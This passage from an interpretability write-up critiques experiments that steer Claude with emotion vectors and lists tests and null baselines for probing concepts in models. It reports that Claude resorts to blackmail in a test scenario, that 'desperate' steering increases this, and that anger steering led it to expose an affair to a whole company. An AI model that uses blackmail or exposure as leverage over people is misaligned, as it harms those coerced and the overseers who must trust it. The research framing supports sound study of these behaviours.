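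Several controls make it unlikely that steering works only by disturbing the model in a generic way. Steering in opposite directions had opposite effects, and steering with an emotion's vector made the matching emotion word more likely and other emotion words less likely. Vectors for other emotions, derived in the same way, provided another comparison. Steering with "happy" and steering with "sad" both reduced blackmail, so a general shift towards pleasant or unpleasant feelings can't explain the results.

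The increases in the blackmail rate are better evidence than the reductions, because blackmail takes planning and many disturbances could prevent it. For example, strong steering towards anger lowered the rate by making Claude expose the affair to the whole company at once.

The study also measured Claude's preferences among 64 activities by having it choose between pairs of them. Claude tended to prefer activities that activated the "blissful" vector, with a correlation of 0.71. This correlation is less certain than it looks because the activities fall into eight categories, such as helpful and unsafe. If activities in the same category behaved alike, there would be only about eight independent data points, and the p-value would be about 0.05 before any correction for testing 171 emotions.

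The steering experiment gives stronger support. Sofroniew and colleagues steered half of the activities at the middle layers and left the other half unsteered as a control. Steering with "blissful" raised an activity's preference rating by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered it by 303. Across 35 emotions, the correlation between an emotion's activation and preference predicted the effect of steering with that emotion ($r = 0.85$). They chose these emotions to cover a wide range of correlations, which tends to give a higher $r$ than a random selection would. The steering was also strong, at half the typical length of the residual stream.

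The evidence for reading is good in the middle and late layers, and the preference experiment shows that adding the vectors in the middle layers influences choices. The matching emotion words and the comparisons between emotions support specificity. Sameness remains untested because the geometry does not show whether adding a vector at an early layer produces its counterpart at a later one.

The main experiments also add or subtract vectors rather than setting an emotion's activation to the value it had on another input. They therefore don't show whether Claude's ordinary "desperate" activations work the same way as steering. In unsteered runs, prompts with higher "desperate" activation did tend to produce more blackmail, which suggests that they might.

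*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) disputes the broader conclusion that Claude has "functional emotions". It argues that emotions in animals reorganise attention, decision speed and motivation, while Claude's vectors only modulate its output. This objection is about what counts as an emotion, so it could still stand even if the vectors passed every test of a learned concept.

### Tests, baselines and false results

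A null baseline is fair only if it goes through the same search over layers and strengths as the concept does.

| Test | Claim | Null baseline | Most common false result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe at each layer | Reading | Random labels that recur in the test data; untrained network | The probe memorises, or reads a cue that accompanies the concept |
| Changing only the suspected cue | Specificity | Equally large edits to irrelevant details | The vector passes because the researcher suspected the wrong cue |
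| Cosine similarity between layers | Sameness | Vectors for other concepts | Similar directions have different effects, or the reverse |
| Arrangement of many concepts | Sameness, indirectly | Shuffled concept names | Different kinds of vector have the same arrangement |
| Consistency error | Sameness | Random vectors | Both layers carry the same wrong concept |
| TCAV at several layers | Use, indirectly | Vectors from random images | All layers agree because of a correlated concept |
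| Matching SAE features | Sameness | A second training run at the same layer | A feature seems to disappear because one SAE missed it |
| Keeping or deleting concepts | Use | The same number of random concepts | A backup or shortcut hides the effect |
| Erasure | Use | Random erasure that removes as much of the activation | Damage to other information looks like use |
| Steering | Use | Vectors of equal length for unrelated concepts | Broken text or a related concept counts as success |
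| Swapping values between inputs | Use | Swapping the whole activation; untrained network | The edit works through a dormant pathway |
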